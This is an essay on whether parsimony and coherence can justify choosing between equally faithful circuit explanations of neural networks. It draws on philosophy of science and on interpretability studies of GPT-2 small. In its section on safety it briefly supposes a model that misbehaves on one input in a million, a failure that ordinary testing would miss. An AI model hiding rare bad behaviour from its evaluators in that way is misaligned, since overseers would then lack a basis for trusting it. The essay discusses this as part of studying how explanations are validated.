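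inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit of 2.9% to 23 models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while their number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Larger models are therefore simpler by one measure and more complex by the other. An explanation that lists parts has to include all 286,000, unless the weaker ones don't matter for the behaviour in question.

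The finding may also hold only for some kinds of network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, neurons gave less complete and less understandable explanations than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. Cammarata found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early image model. After changes to the architecture, but not to the size or training data, 99% to 100% of the layer's neurons were. This fits Sober's view well. The fact that would justify preferring one-job explanations is true of some networks and not others, so researchers would need to check it for each type.

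### Codes that favour what people can understand

Gauderis and colleagues instead choose a measure of simplicity that favours understandable explanations. Under their parsimony criterion, the bits a compression saves must at least offset any added difficulty in explaining the parts. They prove that every compression meets this condition if the code is comonotonic, meaning that whenever one description is at least as short as another, it is also at least as easy to interpret. Compressing with such a code never makes the parts harder to explain, so any saving in bits is enough.

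Three invented descriptions of the same network show what this requires:

| Description | Bits to describe the network | Bits to explain the parts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 2,000 | 300 |
| Second | 1,800 | 250 |
| Third | 1,500 | 900 |

The second description takes fewer bits than the first in both columns. The third takes 300 fewer bits than the second, but its parts take 650 more bits to explain, so this code isn't comonotonic. A researcher could fix the code by assigning the third description more than 2,000 bits, so that a search for short descriptions would stop at the second. But the researcher would first have to know that the third description's parts were hard to explain, which the code was supposed to indicate. The guarantee follows from how Gauderis and colleagues define the code, and it doesn't show that any code in use is comonotonic.

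Norton makes a similar point about scientific language. General relativity was notorious for its difficulty in 1919, but by the 1970s a standard textbook used a mathematical language suited to the theory and presented it as having the simplest geometric foundation of any theory. If the truths about a subject are short in some language, searching for short statements in that language will find them, but finding the language is the hard part.

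Gauderis and colleagues connect their code to real networks through explanatory optimism, which they take from Ayonrinde and Jaburi. The weak version is that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that contains implicit explanations, provided those explanations aren't too complex. The reasoning is that a network good at a task has probably picked up regularities that match the concepts people use for it. If so, it makes sense to give short codes to structures people find easy to interpret, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. The watermark experiment is a reason for caution, because its networks learned to rely on arbitrary patterns that nobody would use to judge the size of a digit.

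Gauderis and colleagues reply that their proofs don't assume optimism. They argue that if optimism is false for some network, compression with a comonotonic code will fail and thereby show that it is false. If no shorter description exists under such a code, no alternative is easier to interpret. But the original description might already be easy to understand, and then failing to compress it wouldn't count against optimism. A search for a shorter description can also fail even though one exists. And if the code isn't comonotonic, compression can succeed while the explanation gets worse, as it does with the third description. To find out whether a code is comonotonic, researchers would have to test how well people understand many different descriptions, and score their understanding by something other than length.

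## The view that criteria can only be checked against one another

To score people's understanding by something other than length, researchers have to choose another criterion, such as how well people predict the network's output. A sceptic can then ask for a test of that criterion too. People who hold the third view think that every criterion needs support. Researchers learn about a network's mechanism only through explanations, and they need criteria to decide which explanations to accept. On this view, they can at most check whether the criteria support one another, and that is enough.

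### Arguments that use the rule they defend

The obvious objection is that such support is circular. Defenders reply that there are two kinds of circularity, premise-circularity and rule-circularity, and that only the first is always bad. An argument is premise-circular if its conclusion is one of its premises. It is rule-circular if it uses a rule of inference to conclude that the rule is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* gives the example "Most inferences following this rule have succeeded, so most inferences following it succeed." The premise covers only observed past cases, but the step from those to all cases relies on the rule itself.

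The best-known rule-circular argument is Richard Boyd's. Scientists rely on accepted theories when they design experiments and choose between hypotheses, and their methods have worked very well. Boyd thought the best explanation of this success is that the accepted theories are approximately true. Scientists mostly arrived at those theories by choosing the best explanation of their data, so he concluded that choosing the best explanation is a reliable method. But he used the same method to reach that conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stathis Psillos defends such an argument provided that using the rule doesn't guarantee a favourable verdict on it and nobody has a reason to doubt it.

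James Van Cleve's defence is that a person can gain justified beliefs by using a reliable rule without first knowing that it is reliable. If small circuits tend to be the right ones, a researcher who chooses them gains justified beliefs about networks and can use those beliefs to argue that parsimony works. But if small circuits tend to be wrong, the researcher could go through the same steps without noticing the error.

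Bad rules can also support themselves. Someone who follows counterinduction sees that most observed swans are white and infers that most swans are not white. Most counterinductive inferences have failed, so by the same rule they can infer that it is not true that most of them fail. Psillos's second condition excludes counterinduction because its record is a reason to doubt it. But people who choose the best explanation also sometimes choose a false one, and according to the encyclopedia, it is unclear how many such mistakes should make them distrust the method. David Papineau claims more modestly that a rule-circular argument is only a consistency check for people who already accept the rule and is not meant to persuade anyone else.

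Defenders add that even deduction has no independent support. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but will not conclude *q*. Achilles persuades it to accept, as another premise, the rule that *q* follows from the first two, but it still will not conclude *q*. It may be unreasonable to demand more than self-support for reasoning this basic.

This defence doesn't extend easily to interpretability, because a preference for small circuits is far less basic than deduction. A researcher can doubt that preference and still reason normally about evidence. Interpreting a test of it may require a general preference for simple hypotheses, for instance to dismiss the possibility that the computer malfunctions only when large circuits are right. But this general preference is a different rule from "choose the circuit with the fewest edges", so relying on it doesn't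 make the test rule-circular.

Psychologists have already tested people's preference for simple explanations in roughly this way. The encyclopedia cites experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people greatly overestimated how probable simpler explanations were. Igor Douven found that people who gave more weight to how well a hypothesis explained the evidence tended to make more accurate judgements. The results are mixed, but both researchers could score the answers without preferring simple explanations themselves.

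### Scoring a rule against its own choices

An invented case shows what happens without an independent score. Four networks each have three faithful circuits, A, B and C. The table gives the number of edges in each circuit and the right answer, which the researchers don't know:

| | A | B | C | Right circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 | B |
| Network 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | B |
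| Network 3 | 7 | 2 | 5 | C |
| Network 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 | C |

One team uses a rule, K, to choose a reference circuit for each of four networks. A second team then scores K by how often it picks the reference circuits. K scores four out of four whether it is "choose the smallest", which is right twice, "choose the largest", which is right once, or "choose the first in alphabetical order", which is never right.

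This test fails Psillos's first condition, since using K guarantees that K passes. Even a defender of rule-circular arguments should therefore reject it.

*MechRL* includes a test that comes close to this. Its agent removes edges from a graph of GPT-2 small, and after each step its reward is the change in

*w*(1 − *k*/*N*) − λ max(0, τ − *f*)

where *k* is the number of edges left out of *N* candidates, *f* is the circuit's faithfulness and τ is the target for faithfulness. The first term rewards small circuits. The second is a penalty for falling below the target, and λ is large, so the agent is in effect looking for the smallest circuit that meets the target.

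*MechRL* checks whether its circuits are genuine by counting how many of the components named in earlier human work they contain. For six behaviours that the agent had not trained on, its circuits contained 42 of the 44 named components. *MechRL* treats the published circuits as ground truth because they were "found by people rather than by our reward". But in the usual human workflow it describes, researchers choose a behaviour and a metric, then remove whatever the behaviour doesn't need until a sparse circuit remains. These researchers had no reward formula, but they were looking for much the same properties.

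The comparison does offer some protection against the agent getting a high reward from a meaningless circuit, because such a circuit probably wouldn't match one that people had found by other means. How much protection depends on how easily a circuit could contain the named components by accident. For the behaviour of choosing "he" or "she", the agent kept 628 of 3,000 candidate edges and recovered all seven components. The graph has 158 nodes, so each node touches about 38 candidate edges on average. If a single remaining edge is enough for a component to count, 628 edges picked at random would miss a node with that many candidate edges less than once in 5,000 tries. A random circuit would therefore probably score almost as well.

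Two other tests in *MechRL*, neither of which uses the published circuits, are more informative. Random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of about zero, and so did the full network after the agent's circuit was ablated. These results are evidence that the agent found edges the behaviour depends on, but they don't show that the smallest such set is the right explanation.

### Testing a thermometer without knowing the temperature

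Hasok Chang's book *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists made progress despite a similar problem. A thermometer indicates temperature through something visible, such as the height of a column of mercury. To convert height into temperature, scientists need to know how mercury expands as it warms, but finding that out by experiment seems to require already knowing the temperature. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "concerning laws").

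The choice of liquid affected the readings. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book of that name, compares mercury, alcohol and water thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts. When he calculated that a mixture should be at 40 degrees, mercury read 38.6 and alcohol 33.7, so he favoured mercury. His calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each degree of warming. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were cooler. De Luc's test was therefore reliable only if his assumption about heat was correct.

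In the 1840s Victor Regnault asked the smaller question of whether thermometers of the same type agree with one another. Mercury thermometers disagreed by several degrees. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5 and one made of ordinary glass read 354. Air thermometers stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other, even when Regnault filled them with air at different densities. The test required no theory of heat, only the assumption that an object has one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value.

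Granados Mateo explains in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that Regnault showed that air thermometers were more consistent than their rivals, but not that they were correct. A thermometer containing a different gas disagreed with the air thermometer by nearly 3 degrees. If several types had each passed the consistency test and still disagreed, the test would have given no basis for choosing between them.

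Chang calls the wider process epistemic iteration. Scientists start from standards they know are imperfect and use them to get results that then correct the standards. Regnault's air thermometer even contained a mercury thermometer to measure the temperature of the air in its narrow tubes, but the tubes held so little air that an error there hardly mattered. Agreement between imperfect instruments can also be some evidence for their results. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank, and critics used other methods to argue that his temperatures were far too high. According to NYU, Chang thinks each of their methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

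The steps have counterparts in interpretability:

| Thermometry | Interpretability |
| --- | --- |
| Finding out how mercury expands seems to require knowing the temperature | Finding out whether small circuits tend to be right seems to require knowing the right circuits |
| De Luc's test relies on a theory of heat | A test of parsimony may rely on a theory of what mechanisms are like |
| Regnault changes the glass or the density of the air and compares readings | A researcher changes the random seed, the text or the ablation method and compares explanations |
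| Scientists use imperfect thermometers to build better ones | Researchers use imperfect criteria to find mechanisms that expose the criteria's faults |

The last step has already happened with GPT-2 small, where the discovery of backup heads showed that a small, faithful circuit could be incomplete. Some criteria would do badly on Regnault's test, such as label scores that change with the random choice of examples.

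The analogy fails in at least two places. An object has one temperature, but a behaviour can have more than one correct explanation, either because the explanations describe the network at different levels of detail or because the network contains two working circuits. Regnault could treat disagreement between thermometers as a sign of unreliability, but if two searches return different circuits, the criterion may be unreliable or both circuits may be real.

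The other difference is that thermometers had fixed points, such as the boiling point of water. Broken thermometers that always read 20 would agree with one another perfectly, and so would researchers who always chose the circuit that came first alphabetically. The broken thermometers are easy to reject because they also read 20 in boiling water. Even the fixed points took work to establish, because water doesn't always boil at the same temperature. De Luc heated water with no dissolved air to 112.2 degrees before it boiled. Without something like a fixed point, a researcher can learn that a criterion gives consistent answers but not whether those answers are related to the network's mechanism.

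### Calibration on known signals

The sociologist Harry Collins thought that scientists often have no such fixed point when they look for something new. *Changing Order* (1985) discusses the physicist Joseph Weber, who reported around 1970 that large metal bars had detected gravitational waves. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To decide who was right, physicists had to know whose detectors worked. But a working detector is one that gives the right result, and the right result depended on whether there were waves strong enough to detect. Collins called this the experimenter's regress. He argued that results alone could not end it, so physicists settled the matter partly through social pressures and negotiation.

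The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied that physicists could test a detector on a known signal. They sent pulses of known energy into the bars, and the critics' method of analysis picked up these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber answered that real waves might not look like the pulses. Collins also stressed this general weakness of calibration, which assumes that the known signal resembles the unknown one. But the critics had also tried Weber's method on their own data and still found no waves.

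Franklin's reply is a serious problem for the claim that criteria can only be checked against one another. In interpretability, researchers can plant a mechanism to serve as the known signal, then check whether choosing the simplest explanation identifies it, without assuming that small circuits are right. A version of Weber's objection also applies, since mechanisms that people design may not resemble those that ordinary training produces.

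### When agreement among checks is evidence

If every check has some weakness, researchers can require an explanation to pass several. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, propose that the field develop shared guidelines and use them to audit published claims. They try out a checklist of ten items for claims about minimal circuits, which rely on different things:

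| Items on the checklist | What they rely on |
| --- | --- |
| Sufficiency, necessity, causal validation | Ablation and similar interventions |
| A claim to be minimal, small size | Parsimony |
| Several random seeds, different ways of breaking ties in the search | Agreement between repeated runs |
| Held-out data, no cherry-picking | A wider choice of inputs |
| Sanity checks | Comparison with null models |

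In their example, a language model applied the checklist to a written explanation of how GPT-2 small completes sentences with the right name. The explanation satisfied eight items and failed the two about seeds and ties, which are the closest to Regnault's test. The language model checked only whether the text gave evidence for each item and ran no experiments on the network. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour.

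Tests of sufficiency and necessity can disagree even when they use the same intervention. The invented network that sorts questions from statements gives the same answers when either the joining unit or the mark unit is held at its average, so the punctuation circuit is sufficient but not necessary. When the units are set to zero instead, the circuit is necessary but not sufficient. The same is true of the grammar circuit. A researcher who required both properties would correctly reject both explanations with either type of ablation.

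Other checks share the same mistakes. Lan and colleagues imagine an audit of a medical model that labels patients' descriptions as urgent or not urgent. The auditors repeat the main experiments with new random seeds and get similar results. They then notice that the study scored each component only by its effect on the probability of "urgent". When they instead measure the preference for "urgent" over "not urgent", several components that seemed important have almost no effect or the opposite effect. Repeating the experiments could not have revealed this, because they all used the same score.

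Checks that share an assumption can provide much less evidence than independent ones. Suppose that a right explanation always passes a check and a wrong one passes a third of the time. If five checks are independent, passing all five favours the explanation by a factor of 3⁵, or 243. Now suppose that all five rely on ablation, and that there is a 10% chance that ablation is misleading and lets any explanation pass. A wrong explanation then passes all five with probability 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 243, or about 0.104, and the factor falls to 9.6. Adding more checks that rely on ablation can't raise the factor above 10, but adding a single check that doesn't would raise it to about 29.

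Parsimony can be a shared assumption too. Two of the ten checklist items favour explanations that describe small circuits, so an explanation chosen for its small size has an advantage on the checklist. A high score is therefore poor evidence that size was a good reason to choose it. Elsewhere, Lan and colleagues warn researchers against a bias towards elegant algorithms, because models may not tend to learn them.

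They also propose software that traces each claim back to the assumptions and experiments behind it, so that when an assumption fails, people can see which claims depended on it. The software would also show which checks are likely to fail together. It would only include assumptions that someone had written down, and researchers who all look for small circuits may not think to record the assumption that one exists.

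## The view that the criteria serve prediction and use, not truth

On the fourth view, simplicity and coherence need no connection to truth because researchers choose explanations for other purposes. Researchers don't need to assume that a small circuit exists unless they want their explanation to describe the network's real mechanism. Some defenders say that simple explanations are easier to use, and others say that they predict better. Kevin Kelly argues that researchers who prefer simple explanations change their minds fewer times on the way to the truth.

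### Accepting an explanation without believing it

Bas van Fraassen gave the best-known version of this view in *The Scientific Image* (1980). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains, he thinks accepting a theory requires believing only that it is empirically adequate, meaning roughly that everything it implies about observable things is true. A physicist could accept a theory of electrons and use it every day without believing in electrons. In *Constructive Empiricism Now*, van Fraassen names two key distinctions behind the view, one between acceptance and belief and the other between what people can and cannot observe.

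On this view, simplicity is a pragmatic virtue, meaning that it is a reason to use a theory but not to believe it.

The line between observable and unobservable is less useful for neural networks, since researchers can read every activation. The closest equivalent is to accept a circuit while believing only that it correctly predicts what the network will do, including when someone changes its activations. Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations might not be a problem if they all help people predict the network, control it or make decisions. In a dispute they mention, Makelov and colleagues warned that some interventions can activate normally dormant pathways, so the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that explanations found this way still let people predict and manipulate the network. Both sides could be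 right, because they wanted different things from an explanation.

But empirical adequacy also covers untested inputs. The punctuation and grammar circuits give the same output on all 1,000 test sentences but different outputs on "You live here?". Someone who accepts the punctuation circuit has to believe it will also be right on that sentence, and the circuit's ease of use is no reason to believe this. Pragmatic virtues can justify a choice between two explanations that make the same predictions everywhere, but researchers usually have to choose between explanations whose predictions differ on some inputs.

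Simple explanations aren't always easier to use, either. Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, note that a nonlinear model with one parameter can produce anything from a straight line to the outline of an elephant, which makes that parameter very hard to interpret. A model with many parameters can be easier to understand than one with few if only a handful of its parameters respond to each input. People can also misread a simple model without realizing it, as academic economists did in one experiment when they drew faulty conclusions from a regression with a single variable.

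### Explanations as answers to chosen questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the idea of usefulness more precise. It treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone asks certain questions about it. The researcher specifies three things:

- μ, which says what questions to ask and how often, such as "What would the network answer if this unit were zero?"
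- ℰ, the set of explanations to consider, such as all the circuits in the network
- *D*, a measure of how far an explanation's answer is from the network's

The score of an explanation *e*, called its risk, is its average error:

*L*(*e*) = average of *D*(network's answer to *q*, *e*'s answer to *q*), over questions *q* drawn from μ

Faithfulness is a special case in which the only question is what the network outputs when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. The best explanation is the one with the lowest risk. People may disagree about which questions to ask, but once they have fixed all three items, the answer depends only on the network.

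The invented network that sorts questions from statements shows how much depends on μ. It answers "question" only when a sentence has both the punctuation and the grammar of a question. If *D* is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risks are:

| Sentences that μ draws from | Punctuation | Grammar | Both needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only sentences like those in the test set | 0% | 0% | 0% |
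| 80% like the test set, 15% with only the question mark, 5% with only the grammar | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| 80% like the test set, 5% with only the question mark, 15% with only the grammar | 5% | 15% | 0% |

A researcher who considered only the first two explanations would choose grammar in the second row and punctuation in the third. The lowest available risk would be 5% in both rows, which suggests that the right explanation may be missing from the list. Nothing in the first row suggests this.

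In this framework, simplicity is either a limit on ℰ or a prior over its members. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts both, provided researchers report them as assumptions rather than findings. It admits that the framework doesn't prevent someone from choosing the three items so that a favourite explanation wins. It also warns that usefulness scores should be compared with scores on networks known to lack the mechanism, because a method can score well on those too.

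### The argument from prediction

In statistics, a simple model can predict better than a complex one even when everyone knows that the truth is complex. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this fact to defend simplicity in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories* (1994). They drew on a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which leads to this score, the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

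AIC = 2*k* − 2 log *L*

Here *k* is the number of adjustable parameters, which the researcher tunes to fit the data. *L* is the probability that the model assigns to the data after this tuning, and the logarithm is natural. Lower scores are better.

The penalty is there because tuning fits the noise in a particular data set as well as its real patterns. Under Akaike's assumptions, tuning a parameter raises log *L* by about half a unit on average, compared with using the value that predicts best. It also lowers the log-probability of a new data set of the same size by about half a unit. Log *L* therefore overstates how well the model predicts new data by about one unit per parameter. Subtracting *k* from log *L* corrects for this, and multiplying by −2 gives the formula.

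Suppose a chatbot picks its answers partly at random. A researcher asks it 100 questions and models how its chance of being right changes with the length of the question. One model is a simple slope with two parameters, and the other is a wavy curve with four:

| | *k* | log *L* | AIC | BIC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slope | 2 | −60 | 124 | 129.2 |
| Wavy curve | 4 | −57 | 122 | 132.4 |

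The curve has the better AIC because its two extra parameters raise log *L* by three. If they had raised it by only one, the curve's AIC would have been 126, and the slope's would have been better.

The last column gives the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces 2*k* with *k* log *n*, where *n* is the number of data points. The slope scores better on BIC. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Forster and Sober see no real conflict here because the two scores can serve different aims: AIC estimates how well a model will predict, and BIC estimates how likely it is to be true. On this reading, a researcher could use the curve to predict the chatbot's answers while thinking the slope is more likely to be true.

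### What carries over to circuits

The argument depends on noise in the data, and a network's activations have none. A circuit also has no adjustable parameters in Akaike's sense, because researchers choose which edges to keep but copy the weights from the network without tuning them. The number of adjustable parameters, *k*, is therefore zero whether the circuit has 5 edges or 500. If anything, smaller circuits require more estimates when researchers ablate with averages, because each part left out needs an average.

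Dubova and colleagues distinguish two kinds of parsimony. A model is parsimonious by components if it has few meaningful parts, and by constraints if it can fit only a few of the possible patterns in data. Quantum electrodynamics, the physics of light and charged particles, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only by constraints. Akaike's argument concerns parsimony by constraints, not the parsimony by components that edge counts measure.

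A circuit can still match the network by luck, especially if a researcher searches through many circuits. If a circuit disagrees with the network on at least 2% of inputs, the chance that it agrees on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs is at most 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1.7 in a billion. A network with 100 edges has 161,700 possible circuits with exactly three edges, so the chance that at least one circuit this inaccurate agrees on all 1,000 inputs is at most 161,700 times as high, or about 0.03%. There are about 17 trillion circuits with ten edges, so the same calculation gives no useful limit for them.

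This protection depends on the number of candidate circuits, not their size. Exactly 161,700 circuits contain all but three of the edges, the same as the number of three-edge circuits, so a researcher who searched only among those would have the same protection. Extra inputs can also make up for a larger number of candidates. With a little over 1,900 inputs instead of 1,000, the guarantee for ten-edge circuits is as strong as the earlier one for three-edge circuits. In interpretability, adding inputs often takes only more computing time. However, neither guarantee covers kinds of input that the researcher never samples.

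### When complex models predict better

Even with noisy data, counting parameters can be misleading. Dubova and colleagues show curves fitted to noisy points from a cubic (degree 3) equation. A straight line is too rigid and a curve of degree 20 swings wildly between the points, but a curve of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as a cubic. This is an example of double descent, in which adding parameters first makes predictions worse and then better again. A likely reason is that when many curves fit the points, the fitting procedure tends to produce a smooth one.

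Simplifying a model helps when the simplifying assumptions are right. For example, there is little evidence that complex models predict whether people will reoffend better than models with a few important variables. But a wrong assumption can create patterns that aren't there. Simple models of brain activity can show oscillations when the activity is only changing slowly across space and time.

Dubova and colleagues therefore suggest sometimes starting with a complex model and compressing it afterwards. They cite work in which simple models distilled from complex ones captured more of the structure in the data than simple models trained on the data directly. In one case, psychologists fitted a large model to about 40 million moral decisions and used it to improve simpler theories of moral judgement. Interpretability researchers already start with a complex model. By analogy, they might look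 for a large circuit that predicts well under many interventions, then simplify it while checking which predictions get worse.

### Fewer changes of mind

Kelly (2004), in *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth*, calls the move from truth to predictive accuracy a bait-and-switch. Kelly agrees that a fixed preference for simplicity can't indicate the truth, any more than a thermometer stuck on one reading can the temperature. But the preference could still help scientists reach the truth by a more direct route.

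Suppose ablations have shown that a behaviour depends on three attention heads. A cautious researcher names only those three and will add another when an experiment shows that it matters. A bolder one guesses that a particular fourth head matters too, but will drop this guess if it has no visible effect on the first 1,000 inputs. The table shows how often each changes their mind:

| When the fourth head's effect appears | Cautious researcher | Bold researcher |
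| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 1 |
| On input 500 | 1 | 0 |
| On input 2,000 | 1 | 2 |

The bold researcher does better if the effect appears early. But in the worst case, the cautious researcher changes their mind one fewer time, whether or not the fourth head matters.

Kelly (2007), in *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, proves a general version of this. In his setup, scientists are trying to find out which effects exist. There are finitely many, none appears unless it is real, and a real one may take arbitrarily long to appear. Kelly compares methods that are certain to reach the truth eventually by how many wrong answers they give, how many times they change their answer, and how late those changes come, taking the worst case separately for each number of effects still to appear. A method does at least as well as every other if and only if it never chooses an answer other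 than the simplest one compatible with the evidence, and keeps that answer as long as it remains the simplest.

This doesn't assume that the truth is simple or show that the current simplest answer is probably right. The advantage can also disappear on average. If there is a 70% chance that the fourth head's effect appears within 1,000 inputs, a 10% chance that it appears later and a 20% chance that it never appears, the cautious researcher will change their mind 0.8 times on average and the bold one 0.4 times. Someone who knows that backup heads are common might therefore have good reason to be bold.

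Circuit search meets some of the theorem's assumptions. A network has finitely many parts, and effects can stay hidden for a long time. In GPT-2 small, a researcher can ablate each of the 144 attention heads individually but can't test all of the about 2 × 10⁴³ sets of heads, and backup heads may matter only when others are missing. The assumption that every observed effect is real is less secure, because ablation can push a network into states it never normally enters. The theorem also requires a method that keeps testing and revising, but researchers often stop searching once they publish a circuit.

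The theorem also doesn't support measuring simplicity by counting parts. For problems where only certain sets of effects are possible, Kelly measures an answer's complexity by the longest chain of possible answers that ends with it, where each answer is contained in the next. Suppose the only possible answers for the sentence-sorting network are the punctuation circuit, the grammar circuit and the two together. Neither circuit contains the other, so they are equally simple, even though the punctuation circuit has one unit and the grammar circuit has three. Both are simpler than the combination. This agrees with the milder form of Ockham's razor, which says not to add parts without evidence, but it gives no reason to choose the punctuation circuit over the grammar circuit.

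The philosopher Simon Fitzpatrick raised a different objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He doubts that reaching the truth in the long run matters when scientists want to predict the next experiment. His objection is especially relevant to someone deciding whether to release an AI model, who can't wait for the long run. Kelly and colleagues continued the debate in 2016.

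### Whether prediction is enough for safety

The main objection to the fourth view is that safety requires explanations that hold for inputs and interventions nobody has tried. Suppose a model behaves badly on one input in a million. The explanation "this model always behaves well" is simple and 99.9999% accurate, and 1,000 random tests would miss the bad behavior 99.9% of the time. Someone who wanted only a simple explanation with good average predictions would accept it.

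Defenders can reply that predicting behaviour in new situations is also an aim, and that researchers can test how well explanations achieve it. In the surrogate framework, researchers could make μ include more unusual inputs and interventions, and make *D* penalise a missed failure much more than a false alarm. Such a test wouldn't depend on parsimony or require knowing the true mechanism.

The reply works only for situations that researchers think of and can produce or imitate. Using a simple explanation to decide what to test can make it harder to think of them. Someone who thinks the network relies on punctuation may never try removing a verb. Dubova and colleagues describe a computer simulation in which scientists with oversimplified models chose experiments to confirm their models, refute them or decide between them. In every setting tested, they ended up with more predictive models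 when they chose experiments at random instead.

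## Whether the criteria single out one explanation

Whatever their justification, simplicity and coherence can settle a choice between equally faithful explanations only if they rule out all but one. Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable when this happens, borrowing a term from statistics. They tested for identifiability in networks small enough to list the candidate explanations.

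### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues' main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit in it without the other neurons and connections, and found 85 that made no mistakes.

They then counted the consistent ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

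Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might implement it. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ. To test a match, they copied activations from the network's run on one input into its run on another, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly. They found 159 ways to match the algorithms to the network's neurons, not counting mappings that a larger one already covered.

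Some of these explanations are easy to dismiss. The 85 circuits include the whole network, and the milder form of Ockham's razor would remove any idle parts. But counting edges can't distinguish between interpretations of the same circuit, because they all have the same edges. Description length could favour interpretations with fewer gates, but the result would depend on which gates have short codes. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one extra node should be enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

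The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Circuit interpretations (median) | Mappings from algorithms (median) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The figures in the middle column are underestimates because the researchers skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping.

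Training a network to compute more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same neurons for many tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Circuits that barely overlap

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for more than one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for circuits in GPT-2 that complete sentences with the right name, and penalised reusing edges from circuits they had already found. They found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit picked the right name every time. The two share 96 edges, while random circuits of the same sizes would share about 46. The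 first circuit is more parsimonious because it has 131 fewer edges, but that seems a weak reason to call it the real mechanism.

It isn't clear, though, that the network uses both circuits at the same time. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, the rest of the network picked the right name only 46% of the time, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's edges. Either the second circuit needs the 96 shared edges, or it works only when the rest of the network is switched off. In the latter case, its perfect score when run alone doesn't show what its edges do in normal use.

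Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times and found only 11 edges that were in every circuit. A circuit made of those 11 edges was over 90% accurate, and one made of just three of them was 86.7% accurate. A researcher would therefore choose the three-edge circuit if they required 85% accuracy, but not if they required 90%.

They argue that none of the three edges is essential, since removing any one from the full network left it at least 99.8% accurate. But removing any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%. A search that could not use any of the three also failed to find a good circuit for the whole task. It succeeded only when Chen and colleagues split the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. The task as a whole may have a common core, even though no single edge in it is essential.

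They also prove that we should expect many different circuits under certain assumptions, chiefly that the output is roughly the sum of the edges' contributions. Suppose a network has 100 edges and each contributes between 0 and 1 to the score of the right answer, to three decimal places. The roughly 17 trillion circuits with ten edges then have only 10,001 possible totals, so at least one total must belong to over a billion circuits. The totals don't have to match exactly, because the network gives the same answer as long as the right name scores highest.

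### How much depends on the analyst

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about the same network. The network was GPT-2 small, and the task was again to complete sentences with the right name. Mahale varied seven kinds of choice that analysts make, such as the type of ablation and the measure of faithfulness, using only options from published software. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the rest produced none that met their threshold.

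A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of where most of it was (early, middle or late layers) and how large it was (sparse, moderate or distributed). Two settings picked at random from the 7,561 have a 73.2% chance of producing different statements. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of settings, was that the behaviour depends on a distributed mechanism in early layers. The second most common, produced by 28.5%, was that it depends on a sparse mechanism in late layers.

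Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed. Comparing these results with random circuits shows why it is important to control for size:

| Pairs compared | Discovered circuits that disagree | Random circuits that disagree |
| --- | --- | --- |
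| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, statement about layers only | 27.1% | 38.2% |

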